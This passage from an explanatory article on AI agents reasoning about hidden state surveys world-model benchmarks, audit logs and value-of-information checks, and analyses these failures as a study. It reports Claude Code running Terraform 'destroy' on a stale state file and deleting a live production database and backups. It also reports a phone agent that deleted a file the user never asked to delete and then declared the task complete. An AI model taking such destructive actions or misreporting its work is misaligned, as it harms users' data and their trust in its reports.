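JS(P_A, P_B) + KL(*M* ‖ *q*).

The first term, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are and does not depend on *q*. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *q* is from their average and is zero when they are equal. More training data or a larger model can reduce only the second term. Once the predictor has learned that the trial renews in half of such workspaces, more examples with the same inputs will not help it predict whether this one will renew.

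Scale helps models use the evidence they have. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that, among pretrained models from five families, larger and more capable ones update their beliefs more consistently with the theorem. But this consistency doesn't help when the input lacks the deciding fact.

*HalluClear* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) judges whether an agent has made a mistake by comparing it with the best policy available to someone with the same information, rather than one that can also read the page's code or knows how the episode ended. Nobody can compute that best policy, so the paper uses human experts who see only what the agent sees. By this standard, failing to guess the renewal terms from the trial page would not be an error, but clicking without looking further might be, since a good policy can include opening the billing settings.

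### StateAliasBench

Liu and colleagues' benchmark, StateAliasBench, isolates this problem with 800 pairs in four families of 200. For each pair, software operated the apps to create two different hidden states, returned both to the same screen, and then took the same action in each.

| Family | How the two histories differ | Shared action | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | One completes a file move, the other cancels it | Search the destination folder | The file is there or missing |
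| Clipboard | They copy different text | Paste into a blank editor | Different text appears |
| Ordered lists | They queue the same songs in different orders | Open the queue | The order differs |
| Timers | They start a timer at different times | Wait, then open the notifications | One timer has gone off, the other is running |

These examples come from 25 templates. Some templates are trickier, such as one in which two ten-song playlists differ only in their last two songs.

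For a fair comparison, the two inputs must be identical, not just look alike. The researchers computed a SHA-256 hash of the complete request each predictor would receive, after its own image processing. This hash is a fingerprint that would almost certainly change if anything in the request did. The two hashes matched in all 800 pairs for all three predictors. The researchers also confirmed the hidden states and outcomes by reading data from the apps and the phone system, which they did not give to the predictors. To check stability, they replayed one pair from each template three times, and all 150 runs ended as expected.

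The predictors were world models, which predict an action's outcome without carrying it out. Code2World-8B and gWorld-8B generate the next screen as web code, and MobileWorld-TEXT-8B describes it in words. A pair counted as correct only if the predictor got both outcomes right.

Given only the screen and the action, all three models scored zero, because identical inputs produced identical predictions, which could not match two different outcomes. A far better model run in the same way would also score zero. The result also depends on the scoring, which requires one definite next screen and does not allow the answer "equally likely to have gone off or not".

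The scores on individual cases do give some evidence of skill. A predictor that always got one member of each pair right would score 50%, but the three predictors scored between 3.1% and 14.8%. Many of their predictions matched neither outcome.

### What history and memory add

The recorded histories contained everything needed to work out the hidden state. Liu and colleagues gave the predictors this information in several ways, without retraining them. The table shows the percentage of pairs correct, averaged over the four families. The recovered-state column applies only where a separate model first worked out the state, and it counts a pair only if that model recovered both states exactly.

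| Information supplied | Recovered state | Code2World | gWorld | MobileWorld-TEXT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen and action only | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full history, given directly to the predictor | – | 15.6 | 15.3 | 5.0 |
| Full history, read by a general model | 17.8 | 12.6 | 20.4 | 17.5 |
| Best of the agent memories (Mobile-Agent-v2) | 27.0 | 35.4 | 37.4 | 31.3 |
| State worked out by a specially trained model | 84.9 | 77.4 | 76.1 | 59.6 |
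| True state | 100 | 86.5 | 89.3 | 70.0 |

The general model, Qwen3-VL-8B, is a fairly small open model. It also inferred the state from agent memories, which are running notes an agent keeps about its progress, completed steps and useful content. These memories helped more than the full history, perhaps because they are shorter, but most pairs remained unsolved.

The large gain came from training a model specifically to report the current state, using 2,538 histories labelled with the true state. Before this training, the model, Qwen3.5-2B, recovered both states in only 15.1% of pairs. It is also smaller than the general reader. Most of the difficulty therefore lay in reading the history, rather than in information missing from it.

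The training examples came from the same four families as the test, but from different recordings. The trained model still recovered 79.8% of states when the same kinds of fact had to be worked out in different apps. In ten further pairs from outside the four families, including microphone permission and the default app for images, it recovered both states in nine. That is encouraging, but ten pairs is a small sample, and another AI system wrote the question about the hidden state each time. An agent on the trial page would have to come up with the question about renewal itself.

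A model given the true hidden state can still mispredict what follows from it, so even perfect inference of the state would not guarantee 100% accuracy. When given the true state, Code2World got all the clipboard pairs right but only 61.5% of the ordered lists.

The predictors relied on the state they received. When the researchers swapped the true states between the two histories in each of 100 pairs, Code2World's predictions matched the other history's outcome in 92% of cases and never matched the outcome of their own. A wrong belief about the state would presumably make the predictions wrong just as often.

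The effect on complete tasks was much smaller. Liu and colleagues tested two agents on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 everyday phone tasks. Both agents used Code2World to compare possible actions. Adding the recovered state raised the success rate from 58.6% to 60.6% for the agent based on GPT-5.4 and from 44.8% to 47.4% for the one based on Qwen3-VL-8B, which is two or three extra tasks per run. The gains appeared in all three runs, and no task that had succeeded without the recovered state failed with it. A small gain is unsurprising, since AndroidWorld was not designed around hidden state and an agent can fail its tasks for many other reasons.

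One of the rescued tasks also shows that a benchmark can count a run as a success despite a harmful mistake. The user wanted one audio file deleted, but in both runs the agent first deleted another with a similar name. It then declared the task complete in the run without the recovered state. When it had that state, it went on to delete the right file, and the benchmark recorded a success even though the user had also lost a file they never asked to delete.

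### Remembering the event but not what it changed

An agent may remember the right events and still infer the wrong state. To test this, Liu and colleagues made 100 pairs of histories involving two files, a target and a distractor. The histories in each pair contained the same kinds of operation, with the same number completed and cancelled, but differed in which file each result belonged to. For example, in one history the agent copied the target and cancelled the copy of the distractor, while in the other it did the reverse.

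A reader that tracked the files individually would give different answers for the two histories in each pair. The reader gave the same answer for both in 50 to 59 of the 100 pairs, whether it had the full history or one of three agent memories. It got both right in at most two pairs.

Lost information explains only part of this. Even when the final memory explicitly named both files, their locations and what had happened to each, the recovered state was wrong in 127 of 160 cases. In one, the memory recorded that the agent had cancelled the copy of the target and completed the copy of another file elsewhere. The target should still have been in its original folder and absent from the destination, but the reader concluded that it was in the destination and no longer in its original folder.

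The same could happen in the shared workspace. Suppose the agent turned off renewal for a survey tool in the morning and left it on for the scheduling tool. Its notes mention both, but when it returns to the trial page, it mistakenly concludes that renewal is off for the scheduler. A record with one line for each tool and its current renewal setting might prevent this where more notes would not, because the agent would work out each change when it happened. Liu and colleagues tried something close to this by training a memory-writing model to record current states. The share of pairs with both states correct rose from 15.6% to 40.6%. All these results come from small readers. A frontier model might make fewer such errors, but the experiment did not test one as a reader.

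An agent can also store a conclusion with too much certainty. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs into several timeouts from an online service and records that "the service failed", when the real cause may have been a temporary limit on requests. The agent then avoids the service, so it never observes anything that would correct its notes. Liao and colleagues call this self-reinforcing error.

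Their remedy is to store several explanations, each with its own probability. When new evidence of strength Δ supports an explanation, its probability rises from *p* to

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − Δ),

up to a maximum of 0.99. With *p* = 0.4 and Δ = 0.5, one observation raises it to 0.7 and a second to 0.85. The explanations remain visible when the agent consults its memory, so it has a reason to try the service again. The method had the best average results on a test of long conversations and one of household tasks in a simulated environment.

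The formula is a shortcut. Unlike Bayes' rule, it updates each explanation separately, so the probabilities need not add up to 1. It also treats repeated observations as independent, although ten timeouts within a minute may have a single cause. An agent using it could still become far too confident, but it would not rule out the alternatives entirely.

### A production database deleted on a wrong belief

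In February 2026, an online course platform lost its database for about a day because of a wrong belief about hidden state. The platform's engineer, Alexey Grigorev, describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, written under the name alexeyondata. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a different website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The move used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources according to configuration files. Terraform keeps a state file listing the resources it manages, and its commands act on the resources listed there.

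Claude Code had advised keeping the two projects separate, but Grigorev combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began creating it all again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process, and asked the agent to find and delete only the duplicates.

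While the agent was doing so, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with an older one describing the live course platform. Grigorev didn't notice. The agent then said it would finish with Terraform's "destroy" command, because Terraform had created these resources and could remove them more cleanly. That reasoning fitted the file that had been replaced, but with the older file in place, the command deleted the live database, which held two and a half years of students' work, along with the network, the servers and the automatic backups.

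AWS found a copy that was not visible in Grigorev's account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Grigorev blames himself for leaving such commands to the agent, and Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, likewise traces the loss to the setup mistake on the new laptop. Grigorev shared the agent's wrong belief and let the command run because it sounded logical.

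The agent skipped the prediction step of belief updating. By unpacking the archive, it had changed what "destroy" would do, but its plan was still based on the earlier situation. The same command could remove some duplicates or the whole platform, depending only on the contents of the state file. That file listed the database and, unlike the vendor's renewal terms, was on the computer where the agent was working.

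## Predicting the hidden effects of an action before taking it

When the agent deleted the course platform's database, it knew what the "destroy" command does but was wrong about the state file the command would act on. An agent can also make the opposite mistake, reading every record correctly but not knowing what its click will do to them.

To predict an action's effects, an agent needs a belief about the current state and a rule for how the action changes it. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the workspace has a usable card on file. If it knows that 80% of trials with a card become paid plans and that trials without one never do, it should put the chance of a paid plan at 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Confirming the card on the billing page raises this to 80%. An agent that believes trials always lapse will predict 0% both before and after checking, because under its rule the card makes no difference.

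*Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) builds this separation into the software around the model. One record holds the current state. Another, called the static world model, holds stable behaviours of the environment, including indirect effects that tools don't report. After an action, the agent updates the current-state record using the tool's reply and any stored rule whose conditions are met. The agent is instructed to keep predictions separate from the actual state and not to invent effects that no rule supports.

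### Proposing, simulating, scoring and choosing

*R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the usual way to plan with a world model, which has four steps. The agent proposes several candidate actions. For each one, the world model predicts what the agent would observe next, and may predict a few steps further. A scoring function then rates each predicted sequence against the user's goal, and the agent takes the action that begins the highest-rated sequence.

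On the trial page, the candidate actions might be clicking the button, opening the billing settings and asking the manager. A good simulation of the click would include a working scheduler, an annual plan and a calendar open to the whole organisation. The scoring function also has to penalise side effects, because if it measures only how close each action brings the task to completion, the click will score highest however accurate the simulation is.

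Most versions of this method also force the agent to choose an action, even if every candidate is bad. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026) try to fix this in *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction*. Their world model describes each action's outcome in words, and a judge model scores it 0 if the action would fail, 0.5 if it would partly complete the task and 1 if it would complete it. If no candidate reaches a set threshold, the model that proposes actions receives the judge's reasons and tries again. But after a fixed number of rounds, the system executes the highest-scoring action anyway. That may be acceptable when browsing a shop, but stopping or asking would be safer before a consequential click.

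Looking further ahead helps only up to a point, because each imagined step builds on the errors of the previous one. Mei and colleagues found that success peaked at about three steps ahead. Extra steps also do little to uncover a chain of automatic rules, because the whole chain can run within one step, between the agent's click and the next screen.

### How assigning one asset can remove others

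Gupta and colleagues give an example of such a chain in World of Workflows, their ServiceNow environment. A company requires each piece of equipment, or asset, to go only to someone with a high enough security clearance. Two workflows run in the background:

- When someone's assigned assets change, the first workflow checks whether that person has more than three. If so, it lowers the person's clearance by one level.
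- When someone's clearance changes, the second workflow removes any assets that now require a higher clearance than the person has.

An administrator asks an agent to assign assets D and E to User X. Both assignments look permissible because each asset requires exactly the clearance User X has. The table follows the request with some invented details: User X starts with clearance 3, asset A requires 3, and assets B and C require only 1.

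| Event | User X's clearance | User X's assets | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request | 3 | A, B, C | The request and the clearance rule |
| The agent assigns D | 3 | A, B, C, D | "Success" |
| The first workflow finds more than three assets | 2 | A, B, C, D | Nothing |
| The second workflow removes A and D | 2 | B, C | Nothing |
| The agent assigns E | 2 | B, C, E | "Success" |

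The agent now believes that User X has five assets and clearance 3. In fact, User X has lost A, did not keep D, and has E without the clearance it requires. Both success messages were true, because each assignment went through.

To predict this, an agent must know the present state, including the clearance, the number of assets and what each requires, as well as both workflow rules. An agent that knew the rules but thought User X had only one asset would expect no trouble from D or E. An agent with all the facts could also simulate other plans. If User X no longer needs B and C, the agent could return those first, and A, D and E would then be within the limit of three. Otherwise, it should report that the request can't be met as it stands.

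### Results with and without a record of every change

The World of Workflows benchmark has 234 tasks. In 67 tasks, the model predicts the database changes that a series of actions will cause, and in another 67 it infers the actions from the changes. In 50, it reads a recorded run and identifies which action broke which constraint. The other 50 are complete assignments for an agent, averaging 13 actions each.

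Gupta and colleagues ran these 50 assignments in two ways. In one, the agent received ordinary tool replies. In the other, it also received the audit log of database changes after each action, including changes made by workflows. The table shows the percentage of assignments in which the agent reached the goal and the percentage in which it did so without breaking a constraint.

| Model | Goal reached, ordinary replies | Without a violation | Goal reached, audit logs | Without a violation |
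|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22 | 2 | 32 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38 | 6 | 42 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32 | 4 | 58 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26 | 8 | 36 | 14 |

GPT-5.1's 2% is only one success in 50 assignments, but all four models improved with the logs, so missing information accounts for some of the failures. In the example, the log from the first assignment would show User X's clearance falling from 3 to 2, and the agent could then decline to assign E. The agent could not prevent the removal of A, because the log arrives after the change.

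The logs left most of the problem unsolved. With ordinary replies, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the goal in 16 assignments, but only 2 of those were free of constraint violations. With logs, it reached the goal in 29, of which 15 were free of violations, so the number with violations stayed at 14. According to Gupta and colleagues, agents lost track of users and records as changes accumulated, and failed to follow chains of effects from one table to another. Sometimes a workflow undid a completed step and the agent still treated it as done. Some assignments were impossible under the constraints, and no model identified them as such, although the instructions required them to report such cases.

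Poor reasoning probably doesn't explain every failure with logs. The logs show changes but leave out the workflow definitions, so an agent can't know about the limit of three assets until it has exceeded it. The researchers also told agents to follow the order of steps in each assignment closely, which left less room to find a safer route. A third version of the test that supplied the workflow definitions would show more clearly which failures come from missing rules and which from poor reasoning.

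Audit logs are also expensive to use, often require special access, and are long. A single update to an incident record produced 88 log entries across four tables. With the logs, the average cost per assignment rose from $1.79 to $3.60 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from $0.14 to $0.41 for GPT-5.1. When models used the logs to find violations in recorded runs, they were usually accurate if a run had only one violation, but did much worse if it had several. The runs with several violations were about twice as long, averaging 109,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), so length may be part of the difficulty.

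Even a complete log does not show which rule caused a change. If User X's clearance falls just after the agent assigns them asset D, the cause could be the number of assets they have, the type of asset or the clearance that D requires. To tell these apart, the agent would need a second case, such as a user who receives D but has only one other asset. In a shared system, a colleague may instead have made the change at about the same time.

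### Predicting changes to the database

An agent that could predict the audit log would get the warning before acting. Gupta and colleagues recommend this, but the models they tested were far from being able to do it. They gave each model the proposed actions, the structure of the relevant tables and some worked examples, but not the workflow definitions. They scored predictions by intersection over union, the number of correctly predicted changes divided by the number of changes that appear in either the prediction or the real log. If ten changes occur and a model predicts six, four of them correctly, the score is 4/12, or 33%. GPT-5.1 averaged 18%, and Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each averaged 22%.

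These scores probably understate what the models understood, because a prediction counted as correct only if every detail matched. For example, writing "0" where the log has "False" was an error. But GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also predicted far too few changes, which is dangerous when the action is consequential.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced all of these models, so these percentages from early 2026 are not a guide to current agents. In July 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that models complete only about half of the tasks in EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA, its version of an enterprise benchmark from ServiceNow. Each task has several checks on the final state of the system, and an agent must pass them all. In one task, an agent that files an extra document in a folder scores zero. The success rate is not comparable with the much lower one in World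 of Workflows, because EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA is not built around hidden workflows.

An agent that can read a system's rules may not have to guess them. *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (2026) describes an agent that does this on a live ServiceNow system. Before predicting how a proposed action would change the database, the agent can make up to 15 queries to look up the business rules the action would trigger, the current values of the records involved, and any further rules the resulting changes would trigger. Because it reads the company's own configuration, its knowledge stays current when an administrator edits a rule. With similar access, the agent in the asset example could find both workflows before assigning anything.

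*Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) compares rereading the rules for every question with building a world model once, through experiments on the system, and then predicting from that model alone. The prebuilt model was more accurate with all three language models tested, mainly because it predicted fewer changes that never happened. It did not correctly predict more of the changes that did happen.

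The same work tested whether agents could keep such a model up to date, using four versions of one system, each differing from the last by a single rule. With every language model, the agent revised a changed rule and added a new one but failed to drop a rule that no longer applied. An agent with this weakness might keep refusing a harmless assignment after the company had abolished the limit on assets. It could also record hidden effects that never occurred, if it updates its view of the current state from stored rules. These results come from a system whose rules the agent could read, as a company's own agent might. A customer's agent usually can't read the rules of an outside vendor, such as the one that sells the scheduling tool.

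### Whether a predicted screen can reveal a hidden effect

Much of the work on world models for computer use predicts the next screen instead of the database. A well-developed example is the model for Word, Excel and PowerPoint in *Computer-Using World Model* (Guan, Yu and colleagues, 2026). It first describes in words what an action will change, then edits the current screenshot to match. If the task is to add a password to a workbook, the agent can preview several clicks and see that "Protect Workbook" opens the right menu.

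This helps with effects that appear on the screen, but not with whether a free trial will renew. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 69% chance that the trial renews, and that the page will show "Trial started" whether it does or not. A perfect prediction of that page leaves the estimate at 69%, because the page is equally likely in both cases. A real screenshot taken after the action would not help either, unless it showed a later page such as the bill.

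A world model could simulate opening that bill, but to predict the amount it would need the renewal rule and the workspace's hidden state. StateAliasBench showed that the screen alone isn't enough to determine that state.

Predictions in words are less restricted because a sentence can mention a charge that no page displays, but whether they do depends on training and instructions. Guan and colleagues trained their text model on GPT-5's descriptions of the differences between screenshots taken before and after an action. An effect missing from both screenshots would normally be missing from those descriptions too, so the model was not trained to predict it. If asked, a general language model might add that free trials often renew, but that prediction would come from background knowledge about free trials rather than from simulating the screen.

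Predicting database changes covers more of the effects that matter, since a new subscription or an altered access setting is a change to a record. But the vendor's database doesn't record how much money remains available on the colleague's card, and a change in access settings doesn't show who will read the calendar.

### The dispute over whether world models help

The gains reported for screen prediction are mostly small. Four agents improved by 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points on Office tasks when given predicted screenshots from Guan and colleagues' model. When the agents also received the text prediction, two of the four did worse than with no world model. Shen and colleagues raised the success rate from 22.7% to 24.5% on 233 web tasks in a test environment, and from 14.7% to 16.0% on 300 tasks on live websites, which is about four more tasks in each case.

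Mei and colleagues report the largest improvement. Their world model uses tutorials for the software to predict what an action will do. On 87 desktop tasks from OSWorld, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 38.5% of the time with this method and 31.2% with the best alternative, a world model without tutorials, which is their headline relative gain of 23.4%. But the method combines a tutorial, a judge that compares several actions, and a simulation, so the comparison does not show which of them produced the gain.

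Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) separated the three in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model When Conditioned on Tutorials*. They paired each of 360 OSWorld tasks and 169 scientific software tasks with a tutorial. People had verified 110 of the tutorials by following them to complete the task, and Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the rest after searching the web. At each step, the agent proposed three actions and a judge chose one. In some runs the judge also received a prediction of each action's result. In others it received the real result, which the researchers obtained by saving the state of the virtual machine, trying the action, taking a screenshot and restoring the machine. The screenshot was as accurate as a predicted screen could be, apart from rare mismatches such as a changed advertisement.

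The table gives the percentage of OSWorld tasks completed successfully, with up to 50 steps per task. The last two columns show the range of results for looking one, two or three steps ahead.

| Model | Judge, no tutorial | Judge with tutorial | Tutorial and text predictions | Tutorial and real future screens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.5 | 46.8 | 39.3–40.2 | 43.1–47.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 47.4 | 57.4 | 51.5–54.0 | 57.5–58.0 |
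| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.1 | 71.0 | 70.2–71.7 | 70.1–72.3 |

The tutorials brought most of the improvement. Text predictions gave no reliable gain and lowered success for two of the three models. Real future screens never gave a statistically significant gain over the tutorial alone. The scientific tasks showed the same pattern. With Qwen3.8-27B, a tutorial raised success from 30.4% to 48.3%, and real future screens brought it to between 49.1% and 49.9%. Without tutorials, the real screens helped somewhat. Looking two steps ahead added about three points for Qwen3-VL-32B on the OSWorld tasks.

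Nguyen and colleagues then used Gemini 3.8 Flash to classify 2,116 failed runs in which the judge had real future screens. The most common problem was that the agent misjudged whether the task was finished, so better simulations would not have helped. All the agents came from one family of fairly small models, and nobody had trained the judges to use future screens. A stronger judge might benefit more from these screens.

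In a related experiment, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did train the judge. Their paper, *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction*, defines a world model's decision value as how much the agent's choices improve when an otherwise identical evaluator also receives the model's predictions. They trained evaluators on recorded phone tasks to recognise the action the person had taken, and measured success by the chance that a matching action scores higher than a non-matching one. On this measure, the agent's own confidence reached 0.775 and a trained evaluator without predictions reached 0.957. Adding predicted screens changed the evaluators' results by no more than 0.0005 in either of two sets of candidate actions.

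The trained evaluator also beat planning with a world model on complete AndroidWorld tasks for all three agents tested. Results on simple web tasks were mixed. The world model did better with one agent (38.9% against 32.0%), and the trained evaluator did better with another (44.4% against 40.8%). The evidence against using predicted screens is therefore strong for phone and desktop tasks where the agent has good guidance, and weaker elsewhere.

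Neither experiment tested the kind of hidden effects that matter on the trial page. Nguyen and colleagues used desktop applications in virtual machines and scored whether the agent completed the task. Their future screens would not have shown any delayed charge or workflow in another department's database. Tang and colleagues counted an action as correct if it matched the recording, so noticing a side effect did not improve an evaluator's score. The results are good evidence that predicting the next screen adds little when an agent already knows what to do. They do not show how much an agent would gain from a prediction of database changes, which could contain information missing from both the screen and the tutorial.

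The success of tutorials is still relevant because a tutorial partly describes rules. If the vendor's help page explains that a trial becomes an annual plan, an agent can learn this without simulating anything. But a help page describes how the product works for everyone, so an agent can't learn from it that this company's administrator made new calendars public, or that the finance system opens a purchase request whenever a new subscription appears.

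## Deciding whether a check is worth its cost

An agent at the trial page may know that free trials often become annual plans but not whether this one will. It can click anyway, decline, or first check further, for instance by opening the billing settings. Checking takes time, and an agent that checked everything would finish few tasks.

### Clicking, checking and declining

Take a single side effect, the unwanted annual plan. Let *p* be the chance that the click leads to it, and *L* the loss if it does. Let *K* be the cost of declining, which here means leaving the team without a scheduler until someone sorts the matter out. A check costs *c* and, for the moment, always gives the right answer. A harmless click costs nothing. If *L* is greater than *K*, the expected costs are:

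- *pL* for clicking straight away;
- *c* + *pK* for checking first, then clicking if the plan won't renew and declining if it will;
- *K* for declining straight away.

Suppose the team is small, so an unwanted year costs 120. Declining costs 8, and opening the billing settings costs 0.5.

| Chance of harm, *p* | Loss, *L* | Click | Check first | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 120 | 82.8 | 6.0 | 8 |
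| 0.1 | 120 | 12 | 1.3 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 8 |

The agent reached the 0.69 estimate earlier, from the missing renewal notice and the card requirement. Checking is the best choice at that level of risk, but it saves only about 2 compared with declining, because the agent will probably decline anyway. When *p* is 0.1, checking saves 6.7, because nine times in ten the agent learns it can safely go ahead.

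If the loss is only 6, perhaps because the vendor bills by the month, the check is no longer worth making. *L* is now below *K*, so the agent would click even if it knew the plan would renew. The formula *c* + *pK* therefore no longer applies. The agent would spend 0.5 on the check and still face an expected charge of 0.6.

The value of information is the amount by which a check lowers the expected cost, before subtracting *c*. For a perfect check with *L* above *K*, it is the smaller of *p*(*L* − *K*) and (1 − *p*)*K*. The check saves *L* − *K* when the harm is real and the agent would otherwise have clicked, and *K* when the harm is not real and the agent would otherwise have declined. The value is highest at *p* = *K*/*L*, where clicking and declining have the same expected cost. With a loss of 120, that is about 7%, and the check is worth 7.5. At 50%, where the agent is least sure whether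 the plan renews, the check is worth only 4. An agent that always checks whatever it is least sure about will therefore sometimes choose a less valuable check over a more valuable one.

Ronald Howard set out the theory behind this in *Information Value Theory* in 1966. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Before Agents Decide*, restate his rule for agents built on language models. The agent should choose the check *e* with the highest value of

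E[*V*(*I*ₑ)] − *c*(*e*),

where *I*ₑ is the evidence it will have after the check and *V* is the expected value of the decision it would then make. Committing now counts as an option that costs nothing and adds no evidence. The rule can only rank the checks an agent has, so if the scheduling tool has no page with the renewal terms, knowing how much that page would be worth is no help. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan also point out that a single cost figure is a simplification, and that privacy and safety may be constraints instead of costs to trade off.

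### Checks that can be wrong

Suppose that instead of opening the billing settings, the agent reads a help article that is right 90% of the time, whether or not the trial renews. With *p* at 0.1, there is an 82% chance that the article is reassuring, and the chance of renewal then falls to 1.2%. Otherwise the article gives a warning, but the chance of renewal rises only to 50%, because false alarms are as common as true ones. If the agent clicks after reassurance and declines after a warning, its expected cost is

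0.5 + 0.82 × 0.0122 × 120 + 0.18 × 8 ≈ 3.1.

That is worse than the 1.3 for a perfect check but much better than declining. With *p* at 0.69, the same article is worthless because the agent should decline whatever it reads. Even a reassuring article would leave a 20% chance of renewal and an expected loss of about 24.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, prove the general result. Let *r* be the reliability of the check, above one half. Let *s* be the chance of a reassuring result, *q* the chance of harm after reassurance, and *w* the chance of harm after a warning:

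*s* = (1 − *p*)*r* + *p*(1 − *r*), *q* = *p*(1 − *r*)/*s*, *w* = *pr*/(1 − *s*).

As the loss *L* grows with everything else fixed, the best choice moves from clicking, to checking, to declining without a check. Checking can be worthwhile only if *L* lies between *K*/*w* and *K*/*q*, because the agent would click even after a warning if *L* were smaller, and decline even after reassurance if *L* were larger. The cost of the check narrows this interval and can remove it.

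For the help article with *p* at 0.1, the limits are 16 and 656. After subtracting the cost of 0.5, reading it is worthwhile for losses from about 22 to 606. The plan for twelve members described earlier would cost 2,880, which is above that range, so the article is not reliable enough to justify that click, and the agent should decline or find a better source. A perfect check has no upper limit if *c* is less than (1 − *p*)*K*.

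The theorem also implies that it is a mistake to score a check by how much it will reduce the risk of the click. Wang and colleagues show that the average reduction is always zero. Before the agent reads the article, the expected loss from clicking is 12. Afterwards it is either 1.5 or 60, and the average, weighted by the chance of each result, is still 12. The agent gains from reading only because it declines to click when the expected loss is 60.

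Two weak checks can be worth running together even when neither is worth running alone, so an agent that considers one check at a time would miss the benefit of combining them. With *p* at 0.69, suppose the agent can consult a second source that is also right 90% of the time and whose errors are independent of the first's. If the agent reads the second source only when the first is reassuring, and clicks only when both are, its expected loss is about 7.4, slightly below the 8 for declining.

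### Putting the calculation into an agent

Wang and colleagues built this reasoning into a gate between an agent's plan and its actions. When the agent proposes an action that would change something, the gate lists the remembered facts the action depends on and estimates the chance that each is wrong. It then runs the check with the highest net value, updates its estimates and repeats. If no single check is worthwhile, it looks for a useful pair of checks. Finally, it allows the action, refuses it, or sends the agent back to make a new plan.

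They tested the gate in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment in which agents send messages and change device settings. The agent first gathered facts in one session. The researchers then either changed some of those facts or left them alone, and let the agent act on what it remembered. The table gives results for 640 test cases, each run three times. The harm column gives the share of cases in which a policy let a harmful action through, excluding cases where the agent had already chosen the wrong action for the task.

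| Policy | Harmful actions let through | Average cost of checks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go ahead | 66.7% | 0 | 68.2% |
| Run every usable check | 23.7% | 1.98 | 74.6% |
| Choose the checks in advance | 0% | 1.84 | 72.3% |
| Choose each check after seeing the last result | 0% | 1.22 | 73.9% |

Running every usable check cost the most and still let through many harmful actions, because that policy didn't account for whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Choosing checks one by one cost about a third less than choosing them in advance, and it let through every safe action. When errors in planning and intention are also counted, agents with this gate still did harm in 7.0% of cases.

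On development data, the gate let through 17% of safe actions when it considered one check at a time, and all of them when it could look two checks ahead.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues varied only the size of the loss, keeping the action and memories the same. The gate ran checks in 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium-loss cases and 62.8% of high-loss cases. In high-loss cases it let through no harmful actions, while a version that ignored the size of the loss let them through 64.2% of the time. In medium-loss cases, though, the full gate also let them through 64.2% of the time, compared with 28.2% for a policy that chose what to check based on uncertainty. The gate is designed to accept a loss that looks smaller than the loss from checking or refusing, so its safety depends heavily on the figures it receives.

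The results were weaker in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, where the researchers used only the core of the method. Choosing checks one by one cost 21% less than choosing them in advance and let through slightly fewer harmful actions (7.9% against 8.4%), but agents completed fewer tasks (28.0% against 30.5%). The test had only 100 tasks, so these small differences could be due to chance. Completion rates differed more between the extreme policies, at 35.5% for agents that always went ahead and 11.0% for those that ran every usable check.

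### The tiger problem

An agent may have to decide on a whole series of checks, with each decision depending on the last result. POMDP methods handle this by planning over beliefs. The value of taking action *a* when the agent's belief is *b* is

*Q*(*b*, *a*) = Σₛ *b*(*s*)*R*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σₒ Pr(*o* | *b*, *a*) *V*(*b*ₒ),

where *b*ₒ is the belief after observation *o*, and *V*(*b*) is the value of the best action in belief *b*. The agent picks its next action after it has seen *o*, so it can respond differently to different observations. That is where a check gets its value.

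Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with the tiger problem. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the door with the reward adds 10 to the agent's score, and opening the tiger's door subtracts 100. The agent can also listen, which subtracts 1 and correctly indicates the tiger's side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a randomly chosen door.

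At even odds, opening a door has an expected value of −45. If the agent listens once and hears the tiger on the left, it is 85% sure the tiger is there, and opening the right-hand door has an expected value of −6.5. A second sound from the left raises its confidence to 97% and the expected value to +6.7. Over the long run, with future rewards slightly discounted, the best policy starting from even odds is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the difference must be five. A less reliable check can therefore be worth repeating more times, provided the penalty for each check is small enough and the errors are independent.

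### A shortcut that ignores the value of checks

Planning over beliefs takes a lot of computation, so researchers often use a shortcut called QMDP, which goes back to Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*. It replaces the formula above with

*Q*(*b*, *a*) ≈ Σₛ *b*(*s*) [*R*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σₛ′ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) *V*_MDP(*s′*)],

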